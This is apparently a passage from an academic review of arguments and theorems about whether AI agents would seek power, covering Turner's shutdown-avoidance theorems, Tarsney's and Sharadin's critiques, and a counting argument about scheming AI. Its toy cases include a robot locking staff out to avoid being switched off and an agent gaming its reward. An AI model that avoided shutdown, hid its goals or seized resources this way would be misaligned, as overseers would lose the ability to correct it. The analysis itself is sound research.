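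Thorstad accepts that training can produce bad goals. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such cases show that advanced systems will be misaligned badly enough to disempower humanity, since many of them involve very simple systems. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had only that goal. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

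This is good evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would take instructions literally because it could not understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do, since a person can know the right answer to an ethical question and still act wrongly. Researchers have also tested how AI systems act when power would help them.

Carlsmith's defenders could also question whether his argument needs all of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That claim covers a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise covers only some of the systems that people deploy. If a thousand companies each release a system and 990 of the systems care enough about people, the other ten could still be a problem. But the defenders would then have to explain why those ten would turn out badly, and the general usefulness of power can't explain that. Bales and colleagues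 draw a similar lesson from Ben Goertzel's objection that safety depends on the specific goals AI systems develop, which human intentions and training methods will limit. They suggest that both sides should pay more attention to which goals are likely.

### How much power is useful

While Thorstad asks whether an agent's other values would hold it back from seeking extreme power, Sharadin asks in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* whether it would have a reason to seek such power at all. He starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom seems to think that an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it, and Sharadin asks what that likelihood should be compared with.

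On one view, an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than if the agent had not done it. Sharadin rejects this using the example of Artie, who wants a job at Princeton. Artie will certainly get it if he writes to the head of department or to the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he didn't write to the head of department, he would write to the dean instead. His chance is therefore the same whether or not he writes to the head of department, so on this view writing to her does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job. Sharadin concludes that we should always compare an action with a specific alternative. Writing to the head of department promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

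A reason to choose one thing over another can sound worse than it is. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he will probably do better if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless you expect those to be his only choices. Sharadin thinks the same is true of AI and resources. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no option in between. It would be more worrying if almost any goal gave it a reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones, but Sharadin says this is simply false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

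Sharadin argues that we can't infer that an AI system would have a reason to acquire as many resources as it could without knowing what it wants. He doesn't deny that resources are useful, or that some systems would have such a reason. He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better, and argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

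In a possible reply, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check its count indefinitely. The theorem-proving system would be in a similar position. With nine computers searching independently, it would fail to find a proof about 11 times in a million, and with ten, about 3 times in a million. So it would still have a reason to get the tenth computer, though an extremely weak one.

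Sharadin suspects that dangerous reasons of this kind, if they exist, are very weak. Bostrom himself says that his paperclip maker would keep checking only if doing so had no relevant downside and no other action had a higher expected utility. If the theorem-proving system has to pay for electricity, or cares even slightly about whoever is using the tenth computer, it will probably leave the computer alone. But if proving theorems is its only goal and taking the computer has no downside, even a very weak reason is enough for it to do so.

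The result also depends on how the institute words its request. If it asks for a proof of one theorem, each extra computer is worth less to the system than the one before. But if it asks for as many theorems as possible, and there are always more to prove, the thousandth computer may be worth nearly as much as the first.

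## What the theorems on keeping options open prove

A system that wants to prove as many theorems as possible has a lasting reason to acquire computers, while one that wants to prove a single theorem soon has almost none. To study how common each kind of goal is, Turner and colleagues built a mathematical model and proved that in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for at least as many goals as closing them off. Thorstad notes that most other theorems about power-seeking build on their model.

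### The futures an agent can choose between

Recall the delivery robot at the fork, which can go left to permanent shutdown or right to a room with exits to three permanent places, here called A, B and C. To compare its plans without mentioning a goal, Turner and colleagues count how often each plan takes the robot to each state. A visit *t* steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit, where γ is the discount rate. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state *s* is the list of these totals:

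**f**(π, *s*) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(being in each state after *t* steps), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

With γ = 0.9, the robot has four plans.

| Plan | Fork | Room | A | B | C | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Go right, then to A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, then to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, then to C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

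We score a plan for a particular goal by multiplying each number in the plan's row by the reward that the goal gives to the corresponding state, then adding up the results. The same table works for every goal because it describes only the building.

*F*(*s*) is the set of visit distributions an agent can bring about from *s*, and *F*(*s* | *a*) is the set of those it can bring about by taking action *a* first. At the fork, going right gives three visit distributions and going left gives one. The theorems apply only if the larger set *contains a copy* of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

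The fork narrowly fails this test. If we swap the names "shutdown" and "A" in the first row, we get a plan with 9 visits to A, but the robot can manage only 8.1 because it has to pass through the room first. If the left corridor had an anteroom, where the robot spent one step before shutting down, going left would mean 1 visit to the fork, 0.9 to the anteroom and 8.1 to shutdown. Swapping the anteroom with the room, and shutdown with A, would then give exactly the plan of going to A. Going right would therefore offer a copy of everything on the left, as well as B and C.

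### What counts as "most" goals

There are infinitely many possible goals, so saying that most of them favour going right needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one goal at a time and consider all the ways of handing out the same rewards to different states. Each of these permutations is itself a goal, and together they form the original goal's *orbit*. Most goals favour one option over another, in their sense, if in every orbit at least as many goals favour the first option as favour the second.

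Suppose the four permanent states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in some order, and the robot cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, one of the three states beyond the room gets it, so going right is the best choice.

We can shuffle a probability distribution over goals in the same way, by changing which states it applies to. This matters because POWER, the average value an optimal agent could obtain across many goals, depends on such a distribution. The two main theorems below use ≥ₘₒₛₜ to mean "at least as great, for most goals or distributions of goals".

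**More options usually mean more POWER.** Whenever *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′), we have, at any discount rate γ,

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ).

**Moving towards more options tends to be optimal.** Let P(*s*, *a*, γ) be the probability that action *a* is optimal in state *s*. If *F*(*s* | *a*) contains a copy of *F*(*s* | *a*′), and the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a*′ only by taking those actions at *s*, then for every γ,

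P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*s*, *a*′, γ).

The proof relies on the swap. Suppose going left, through the anteroom, is strictly better for some goal. If we exchange the rewards of the anteroom and the room, and those of shutdown and A, going right becomes strictly better, because it now offers everything that made going left attractive. The swap never turns two different goals into the same goal, so each goal that favors going left is matched by a separate goal that favors going right. At least as many goals therefore favor going right as favor going left.

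### Shutdown and the patient robot

Without the condition about copies, the result can fail. Suppose the robot is at the original fork, with no anteroom, and has a discount rate of 0.5. Going right is then worth the average of the room's reward and the best place's reward, while going left is worth shutdown's reward. If the five rewards are 0, −1, −3, −9 and −30, there are 120 ways to assign them to the room, the three places and shutdown, and shutdown is better in 66 of them. The robot has more places to go on the right, but it has to pass through the room first, and the room's reward is often low.

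Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely have the exact symmetry these theorems need. They therefore prove a second group of theorems about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. Such an agent can ignore what happens along the way, because only the states it ends up in affect the average. If there are three or more states in which it could stay forever, it will tend not to end up in any particular one. An agent can pass through most states without staying in them, as a robot might cross the middle of a room, but it can't leave permanent shutdown. So an agent that tends not to end up shut down must tend to avoid shutdown altogether. Their claim about shutdown rests on this result. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" state and one who survives can still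 reach thousands of others.

We can calculate how the fork behaves between these extremes. As before, let each state's reward be an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot should go right if

(1 − γ) × (the room's reward) + γ × (the best place's reward)

is greater than the reward for shutdown. The room's reward averages 1/2 and the best of the three places averages 3/4, so the proportion of goals that favour going right is

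(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

A robot that cares only about the next step goes right for half of these goals, and one with a discount rate of 0.5 does so for 62.5 per cent. As the robot discounts the future less and less, the proportion approaches 3/4. That figure depends on the even spread of rewards. The theorems cover every orbit, but they show only that at least as many goals in each orbit favour going right as going left.

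The theorems also don't show that an optimal agent always moves towards more POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet when rewards are drawn at random, going north is optimal only a third of the time. The agent can reach more places by going north, but for most goals it would be a detour. Similarly, a traveller can reach more towns from the central station than from her local stop, but she has no reason to go there if the bus she wants leaves from the local stop.

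Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems assume an agent that chooses perfectly in a finite environment it can fully observe. They also point out that the permutations of a goal may not be equally likely in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards.

### Agents that can be pointed at many outcomes

No real system acts optimally, so the assumption of optimality looked like a serious limitation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the decision procedure is *retargetable*. The procedure can be anything that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, a reward used in training, or just a number, and produces a decision. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if some fixed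 permutation of θ makes it choose an outcome in *B* whenever it would otherwise have chosen one in *A*.

In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If dying has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the player chooses to die. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it go for the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it go for the apple. For every assignment of utilities that leads to death, there are therefore two others that lead to survival. In general, if *n* permutations each turn a choice of *A* into a choice of *B*, and never produce the same parameter twice, then

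at least *n* times as many parameters in each orbit lead to *B* as lead to *A*.

The 2021 theorems showed only that at least as many permutations of the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This theorem gives a minimum ratio. At the fork, a patient robot can be redirected away from shutdown in three ways, so at least three times as many permutations favour going right as favour shutdown. This holds however unevenly we draw the original rewards.

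The theorem also applies to some decision-makers that ignore their utilities. For example, a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time and counts as retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing an outcome at random from acting at random at each step. Driving to a randomly chosen destination takes skill, while turning the steering wheel at random usually runs the car off the road. The theorem does not apply to a player that always chooses to die, whatever the parameter, because that player is not retargetable.

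The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter controls. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and treasure, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the parameter sets a separate reward for each action, four fifths of its permutations favour a fatal action. If it sets rewards for the situations the player could be in much later, most permutations favour climbing down, because the player can reach far more of those situations by surviving. Both results follow from the theorem. To predict survival, then, we have to assume that changing the parameter changes which distant outcomes the system aims at, and that the system can work out how to reach them.

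Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning methods will increasingly meet this condition. DQN, a method from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its reward could make it fetch treasure from another room. Go-Explore, a later method that solved the game, explores far more and so should be easier to retarget. Similarly, they say, an agent that can't yet work out how to avoid being switched off won't do so, whatever its reward. On this view, if a weak agent doesn't resist being switched off, that is poor evidence that a stronger one won't.

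This argument has a gap between the reward and the agent's own goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, but don't prove, that different rewards would train different goals into an advanced agent, and they compare this to changing what a person finds rewarding. In a footnote, they say they use "reward function" loosely, because a reward shapes an agent during training but doesn't guarantee that the agent will later try to maximise it.

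### Goals that fit the training

People train AI systems and throw out or correct versions that behave badly, so they do not choose a system's goals by shuffling rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much training changes the theorems' conclusions. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent in a game called CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

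Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent into a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Its training rewards therefore place no limits on the rewards it might attach to what lies ahead, and we can shuffle those rewards without leaving the compatible set. If the agent can reach *n* states that it could visit again and again, and it discounts the future little enough, then

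at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Suppose engineers trained the delivery robot in one building and then sent it to the fork in another. If it has three places to go, going right is the better choice under at least 3/4 of the goals that fit its training.

The true figure can be much higher than this minimum. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the robot receives the reward for shutdown only once but can keep collecting reward in any of the three places. At a discount rate of 0.9, a place beyond the room is worth nine times that place's reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for fewer than one goal in 2,900. But the result also requires that no reward be negative. If a robot loses a point for every minute it runs, wherever it is, and loses nothing more after shutdown, shutdown is its best option.

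Their most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. By their definition, the set includes goals that require arbitrary behavior on unfamiliar levels of CoinRun, such as standing still on every level with an even number of obstacles. The real agent instead kept running to the end, as it had learned to do. Training seems to influence what a system does in new situations even when the data fit many alternatives. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they would like others to relax, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

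### An agent that takes resources from places it doesn't care about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a different kind of model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their agent uses resources in several regions of a world, and its actions in one region can yield resources for another. Suppose an agent cares what happens in its workshop but is indifferent to a nearby forest. If cutting down the forest yields more timber than it uses up, and the timber would be useful in the workshop, then leaving the forest alone is not optimal. This example is closer to the worry about AI than a robot avoiding shutdown is, because it shows how an agent's gain could be someone else's loss. But the conclusion depends on the agent caring too little about the forest and not having a source of timber that takes fewer resources.

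### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. The first, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the argument requires showing that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but the theorems concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown. Shutdown matters mostly later, when people discover that a system is trying to disempower them and want to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with a discount rate near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

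The fork example supports Thorstad here, because the robot goes right for three quarters of the goals and nobody is any worse off. To get a result about harm, we have to add people. Suppose staff will come to the room and switch the robot off unless it locks them out. Locking the door now leads to three places and not locking it leads to shutdown, so the same three quarters of goals favour locking it. But if the robot could reach the same places just as quickly through a back door, none of those goals would give it a reason to prefer locking the staff out. So the theorems support a conclusion about power over people only when overpowering them is the way to keep options open. Whether that would be true of an advanced AI depends on its circumstances, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others.

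A defender could reply that avoiding shutdown is bad enough by itself, because the off-switch may be the designers' best chance to correct a flaw they missed. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously as one step in the argument, but we would still need to know what the system would do after avoiding shutdown.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that if the theorems describe the threat correctly, designers could easily remove it. Instead of a single shutdown state, they could offer the agent "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Thorstad suggests that each state could correspond to an internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems then imply that entering it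 tends to be optimal.

Suppose we replace shutdown at the fork with a Dreamland of *k* states. For a very patient robot, the proportion of randomly drawn goals that favour Dreamland is then *k*/(*k* + 3). With one state, Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown and the proportion is 1/4. It rises to 4/5 with 12 states and to 97 per cent with 97.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give us an easy way to make AI safe. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. He has considerable sympathy for that answer. But if an agent can treat a thousand states as one, we can infer little about whether it will enter shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

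The second answer seems right, and it need not be as damaging as Thorstad suggests. If every state in Dreamland has the same reward, the robot is again choosing between one thing and three, and 3/4 of randomly drawn goals favour the room. But anyone who gives this answer must explain why A, B and C should count as three things. If they are three identical cupboards, they should have the same reward too, and only half of goals would then favour going right.

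The kinds of goals people give to AI systems often do give an agent a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however large we make it. A goal about parcels, for example, distinguishes between places with parcels to deliver and places without them, but not between two ways of counting sheep. But this reason comes from what the goal is about. Tarsney argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, since that thesis is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

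### What permutations say about an actual agent

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, regardless of what it would have done with other values. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to shuffle these values, and in 18 of them he would do best to commit a crime. It doesn't follow that he is probably a criminal, or even that he is lucky not to be one. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of permutations that favor crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

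The best reply is that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's values needs some starting assumption. Turner and colleagues say that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary goal to favour power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. That may be so, but they immediately add that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. Thorstad thinks that even an imperfectly trained superintelligence could learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. It would not need perfect moral judgment to learn this, just as he doesn't need it to leave the old lady alone.

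His comparison works less well for systems whose training never dealt with shutdown, because a lifetime of experience with other people has specifically taught him not to rob them. Suppose engineers reward a robot only for delivering parcels, and it learns to value exactly that. At the fork it will go right if there are parcels beyond the room, because it can't deliver any after shutdown. We can predict this without counting permutations, because we know that the robot wants to deliver parcels and doesn't also want to obey the staff. If the engineers had taught it to value obedience enough, it would go left when asked. When we know such facts about an agent, they are better evidence than the vote.

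### Turner's reservations

Turner himself once drew strong conclusions from the theorems. He wrote in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that they suggested an agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. He predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though he did not claim that the theorems established this figure.

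Two years later, Turner had changed his mind about what such theorems can show. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says that he "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise their reward. He argues that in the methods developers actually use, the reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A trained network may behave in ways that earn reward without having reward as its goal. If so, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions doesn't show what most trained networks will do. In a footnote, he lists the 2021 and 2022 papers as his own contributions to "irrelevant counting arguments".

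His essay is mainly about a different counting argument, which concerns schemers, AI systems that pretend to share people's goals while secretly pursuing their own. According to that argument, a schemer could do well in training with almost any goal, while an honest system would need a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. Suppose a network is trained on a sample of the tens of millions of pairs of four-digit numbers. An enormous number of functions give the right answer for every pair in the sample and nonsense for nearly all the others, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the functions that fit the sample add correctly. Yet networks trained this way learn to add numbers they have never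 seen.

The mistake is to assume that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data. Turner thinks a better argument would have to consider how many settings of a network's parameters produce each kind of behaviour, and he thinks nobody understands networks well enough to do this. The same point weakens Krakovna and Kramar's result, which assumes the goal is chosen at random from those that fit the training. The proofs still hold, and trained systems may still be unsafe, because if training favours some goals over others, those goals could lead to power-seeking more often than the vote suggests.

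Turner also limited his optimistic claims to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from people's ratings of their answers. He expressly excluded systems trained to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on tasks that reward it for results, until it learned to pursue goals in many circumstances, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default.

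## What follows for any agent that maximises expected utility

The theorems about Markov decision processes assume an agent that collects rewards over time, and Turner now doubts that training produces such agents. Tarsney makes the weaker assumption that the agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, whatever its goals are.

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. The tree is finite and has at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each choice it might face, and can include choosing at random. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, so it amounts to a lottery. At any point in the tree, the agent can therefore choose from a set of lotteries, and Tarsney compares the power of two positions by comparing these sets.

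Suppose a ship will end up at one of three ports, in the north, east or west. With its small engine, it reaches the port the captain aims for 60 per cent of the time, and the wind takes it to each of the others 20 per cent of the time. A larger engine would change these figures to 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The captain can also toss a coin to decide whether to aim for the north or east port. With the small engine, this gives her a 40 per cent chance of reaching each of those two and a 20 per cent chance of reaching the west port. Her set of lotteries contains the three she gets by aiming for one port and every mixture of them.

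Tarsney acknowledges that expected-utility maximisation is still a substantial assumption. Some writers defend it by arguing that agents who violate it can be led into choices that guarantee a loss, so any process that improves agents will remove the violations. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. But the assumption allows an agent to prefer any outcome, which a thesis about most goals requires.

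### Goals drawn at random

To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utilities at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*: shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is *regular*: every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some chance of containing the agent's.
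- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

He doesn't assume that utilities are evenly spread or that the utility of one outcome is independent of the utilities of others. A "random agent" maximises expected utility with utilities drawn in this way and picks at random when two options are equally good.

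Suppose a ranking of positions puts X above Y, and a random agent has to choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose X, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses X with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every pair that the ranking covers and every distribution that meets the three conditions.

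### Four ways to have more power

Under Tarsney's first notion of power, *inclusion*, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose the captain can have a chart of the northern coast, which raises her chance of reaching the northern port from 60 to 80 per cent but doesn't help her reach the other ports. Any captain can ignore the chart, so none does better without it.

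To prove strict convergence, Tarsney has to show that some agents do better with the larger set. We can plot each lottery as a point, using its probabilities as coordinates. Because the agent can mix its strategies, the smaller set has no dents or holes, so we can draw a flat boundary between it and any lottery outside it. Some utility function rises in the direction that crosses this boundary, and an agent with that function prefers the outside lottery to everything in the smaller set. It would still prefer that lottery if its utilities were slightly different, so a range of utility functions favours the larger set, and by regularity this range has a positive probability. All other agents are indifferent and pick at random, so more than half of random agents choose the larger set.

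A captain gains from the chart if the northern port is her favourite, or if it is her second choice and nearly as good as her favourite. If utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 39 per cent of captains gain. If half of the indifferent captains also take the chart, the total who take it is about 69 per cent.

The second notion, *interiority*, is stricter. The larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. The larger engine meets this condition because it makes every port easier to reach. The proof starts from the best lottery the agent could get in the weaker position. In the stronger position, it can also get every lottery very close to that one. Since it doesn't value all outcomes equally, it can do better by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. So every captain who cares where she ends up takes the larger engine.

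We can't use inclusion to compare a chart of the northern coast with charts of the eastern and western coasts, because each option offers something the other doesn't. But if we don't know where the captain wants to go, two charts seem to give her more power than one. Tarsney's other two notions account for this by letting us swap the names of outcomes before comparing the sets.

| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | Strongest convergence |
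|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery in Y, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | X's lotteries surround all of Y's | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers every lottery in Y after a swap of names, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | X's lotteries surround all of Y's after a swap of names | Strict |

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because the extra lotteries may be useless to everyone who would otherwise have chosen Y. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does, so the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down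 if it prefers the second. These two preferences are equally likely.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases, but it doesn't determine what every agent will choose. Suppose one ship has no working rudder and has a 76 per cent chance of drifting to the northern port and a 12 per cent chance of drifting to each of the other two. A second ship reaches the eastern port 90 per cent of the time if it aims there, but reaches the northern or western port only 60 per cent of the time when it aims for one of them. When it misses, it is equally likely to end up at either of the other two ports. If we swap north and east, the first ship's only lottery lies inside the second ship's set of lotteries. More than half of random captains will therefore take the second ship, but a captain who cares only about reaching the northern port will take the first.

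### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate three familiar claims about what agents would pursue, one of which is that they would pursue survival. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so only one lottery remains. If it survives, it can presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well. Survival therefore gives it more power by inclusion, and typically by interiority too. Tarsney calls the assumption about doing nothing a modest idealisation, which can fail when others respond to an agent's mere presence. For example, a deposed dictator who does nothing may still attract plotters, so her survival could make a peaceful succession impossible.

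Information works in a similar way. Suppose a captain knows that one of two sea lanes leads north and the other east, but not which is which. Either lane gives her a 50 per cent chance of reaching each port. If a pilot tells her for free, she can reach whichever port she likes, and she can still get the original lottery by ignoring him. Free information therefore never shrinks her set of lotteries. Money, energy and computing power resemble the larger engine to the extent that they help with every goal. Tarsney admits that treating them this way takes quite a bit of idealisation, since wealth, for example, doesn't help someone whose goal is to live on charity.

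The first two results also have consequences for risk. Suppose that fitting the larger engine might go wrong and leave the ship at the captain's least favourite port. A captain who likes only one port would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, because the larger engine raises her chance of getting there from 60 to 80 per cent. A captain who dislikes only one port would accept up to about 11 per cent, because the engine raises her chance of avoiding that port only from 80 to 90 per cent. Every other captain's limit is somewhere in between. So without knowing where a captain wants to go, we can predict that she will accept a 10 per cent risk and refuse a 30 per cent one.

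Most real actions rule out some things that the alternatives would have allowed, so neither inclusion nor interiority can rank the actions against those alternatives. Tarsney compares his results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which can be informative even though no real game goes on forever.

### A choice that no ranking can predict

A measure that ranked every pair of positions would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no such measure can be even weakly convergent. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and with four it uses the following choice.

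Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. One agent might dislike a single outcome and be fully satisfied with any of the others, while another might like a single outcome and place no value on the rest.

| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
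|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent chooses A because it can remove the outcome it dislikes, and the second chooses B because it can make the outcome it likes more probable. A random agent will almost certainly choose A if nearly all agents are like the first, and B if nearly all are like the second. A distribution containing only one of these types would not be regular, but a regular distribution can come arbitrarily close to it. Tarsney's three conditions therefore do not determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

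A complete ranking has to put A above B, put B above A, or rank them equally. For each of these, some distribution that meets the conditions will make the ranking wrong. One measure that Tarsney considers takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. A and B both score 31/48 on this measure. They are also equal, at 0.6, if we average the expected utility of each option over evenly spread goals, in the manner of POWER. But an agent that is easy to please, or one that is hard to please, will not be indifferent between them.

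These agents want different kinds of power. Someone who would be happy in almost any job mainly wants protection against the one she would hate, while someone who would be happy only as a concert pianist wants whatever makes that career more likely. Tarsney also mentions agents that value most outcomes about equally, which care mainly about a few exceptions, and agents that divide outcomes into good and bad halves, which want to end up in the good half but don't care much where. To say which kind of power most agents would prefer, we need to know something about how they got their goals. If utilities were evenly spread, exactly half of all agents would prefer A and the other half would prefer B.

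### When near-absolute power is within reach

The difficulty largely disappears if one of the options is absolute power, by which Tarsney means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can have a higher expected utility than this, whatever the agent wants. No agent can have such power, but expected utility changes smoothly with probability, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as well off.

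An agent may still turn down near-absolute power. Suppose that, instead of B, the agent could pick any of the four outcomes and have a 97 per cent chance of getting it, with a 1 per cent chance of each of the others. The agent that likes only one outcome would raise its expected utility from 1/3 to 0.97. The agent that dislikes only one would get 0.99, which is less than the 1 it already gets from A. Tarsney therefore says that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are too great.

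Whether an agent will gamble on absolute power depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose an agent with option A can take this gamble but gets its worst outcome if it fails. If utilities are evenly spread, 95.5 per cent of agents will gamble when the chance of success is 90 per cent, but only 12.5 per cent will when it is 50 per cent. So we can predict much more about an AI system that has a good chance of overpowering everyone else than about one surrounded by equally strong rivals. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if AI agents will live in such a world, we may be able to predict relatively little about what they will do from the usefulness of power.

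An agent could also dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its results. If this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, we can't be certain that the agent will take any particular action, so absolute convergence fails. Tarsney expects the weaker forms of convergence to hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it is more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. If developers trained the agent not to seek power, the observer would have such a reason.

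### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from similar assumptions but finds less support for instrumental convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us, and represents those desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy the agent equally well on average, and that each world is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. He also assumes that learning how much the agent likes one world doesn't change what we expect about any other.

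These assumptions are stronger than Tarsney's because they exclude populations made up mainly of agents that are easy to please, or mainly of agents that are hard to please. Under these assumptions, A and B always come out equal.

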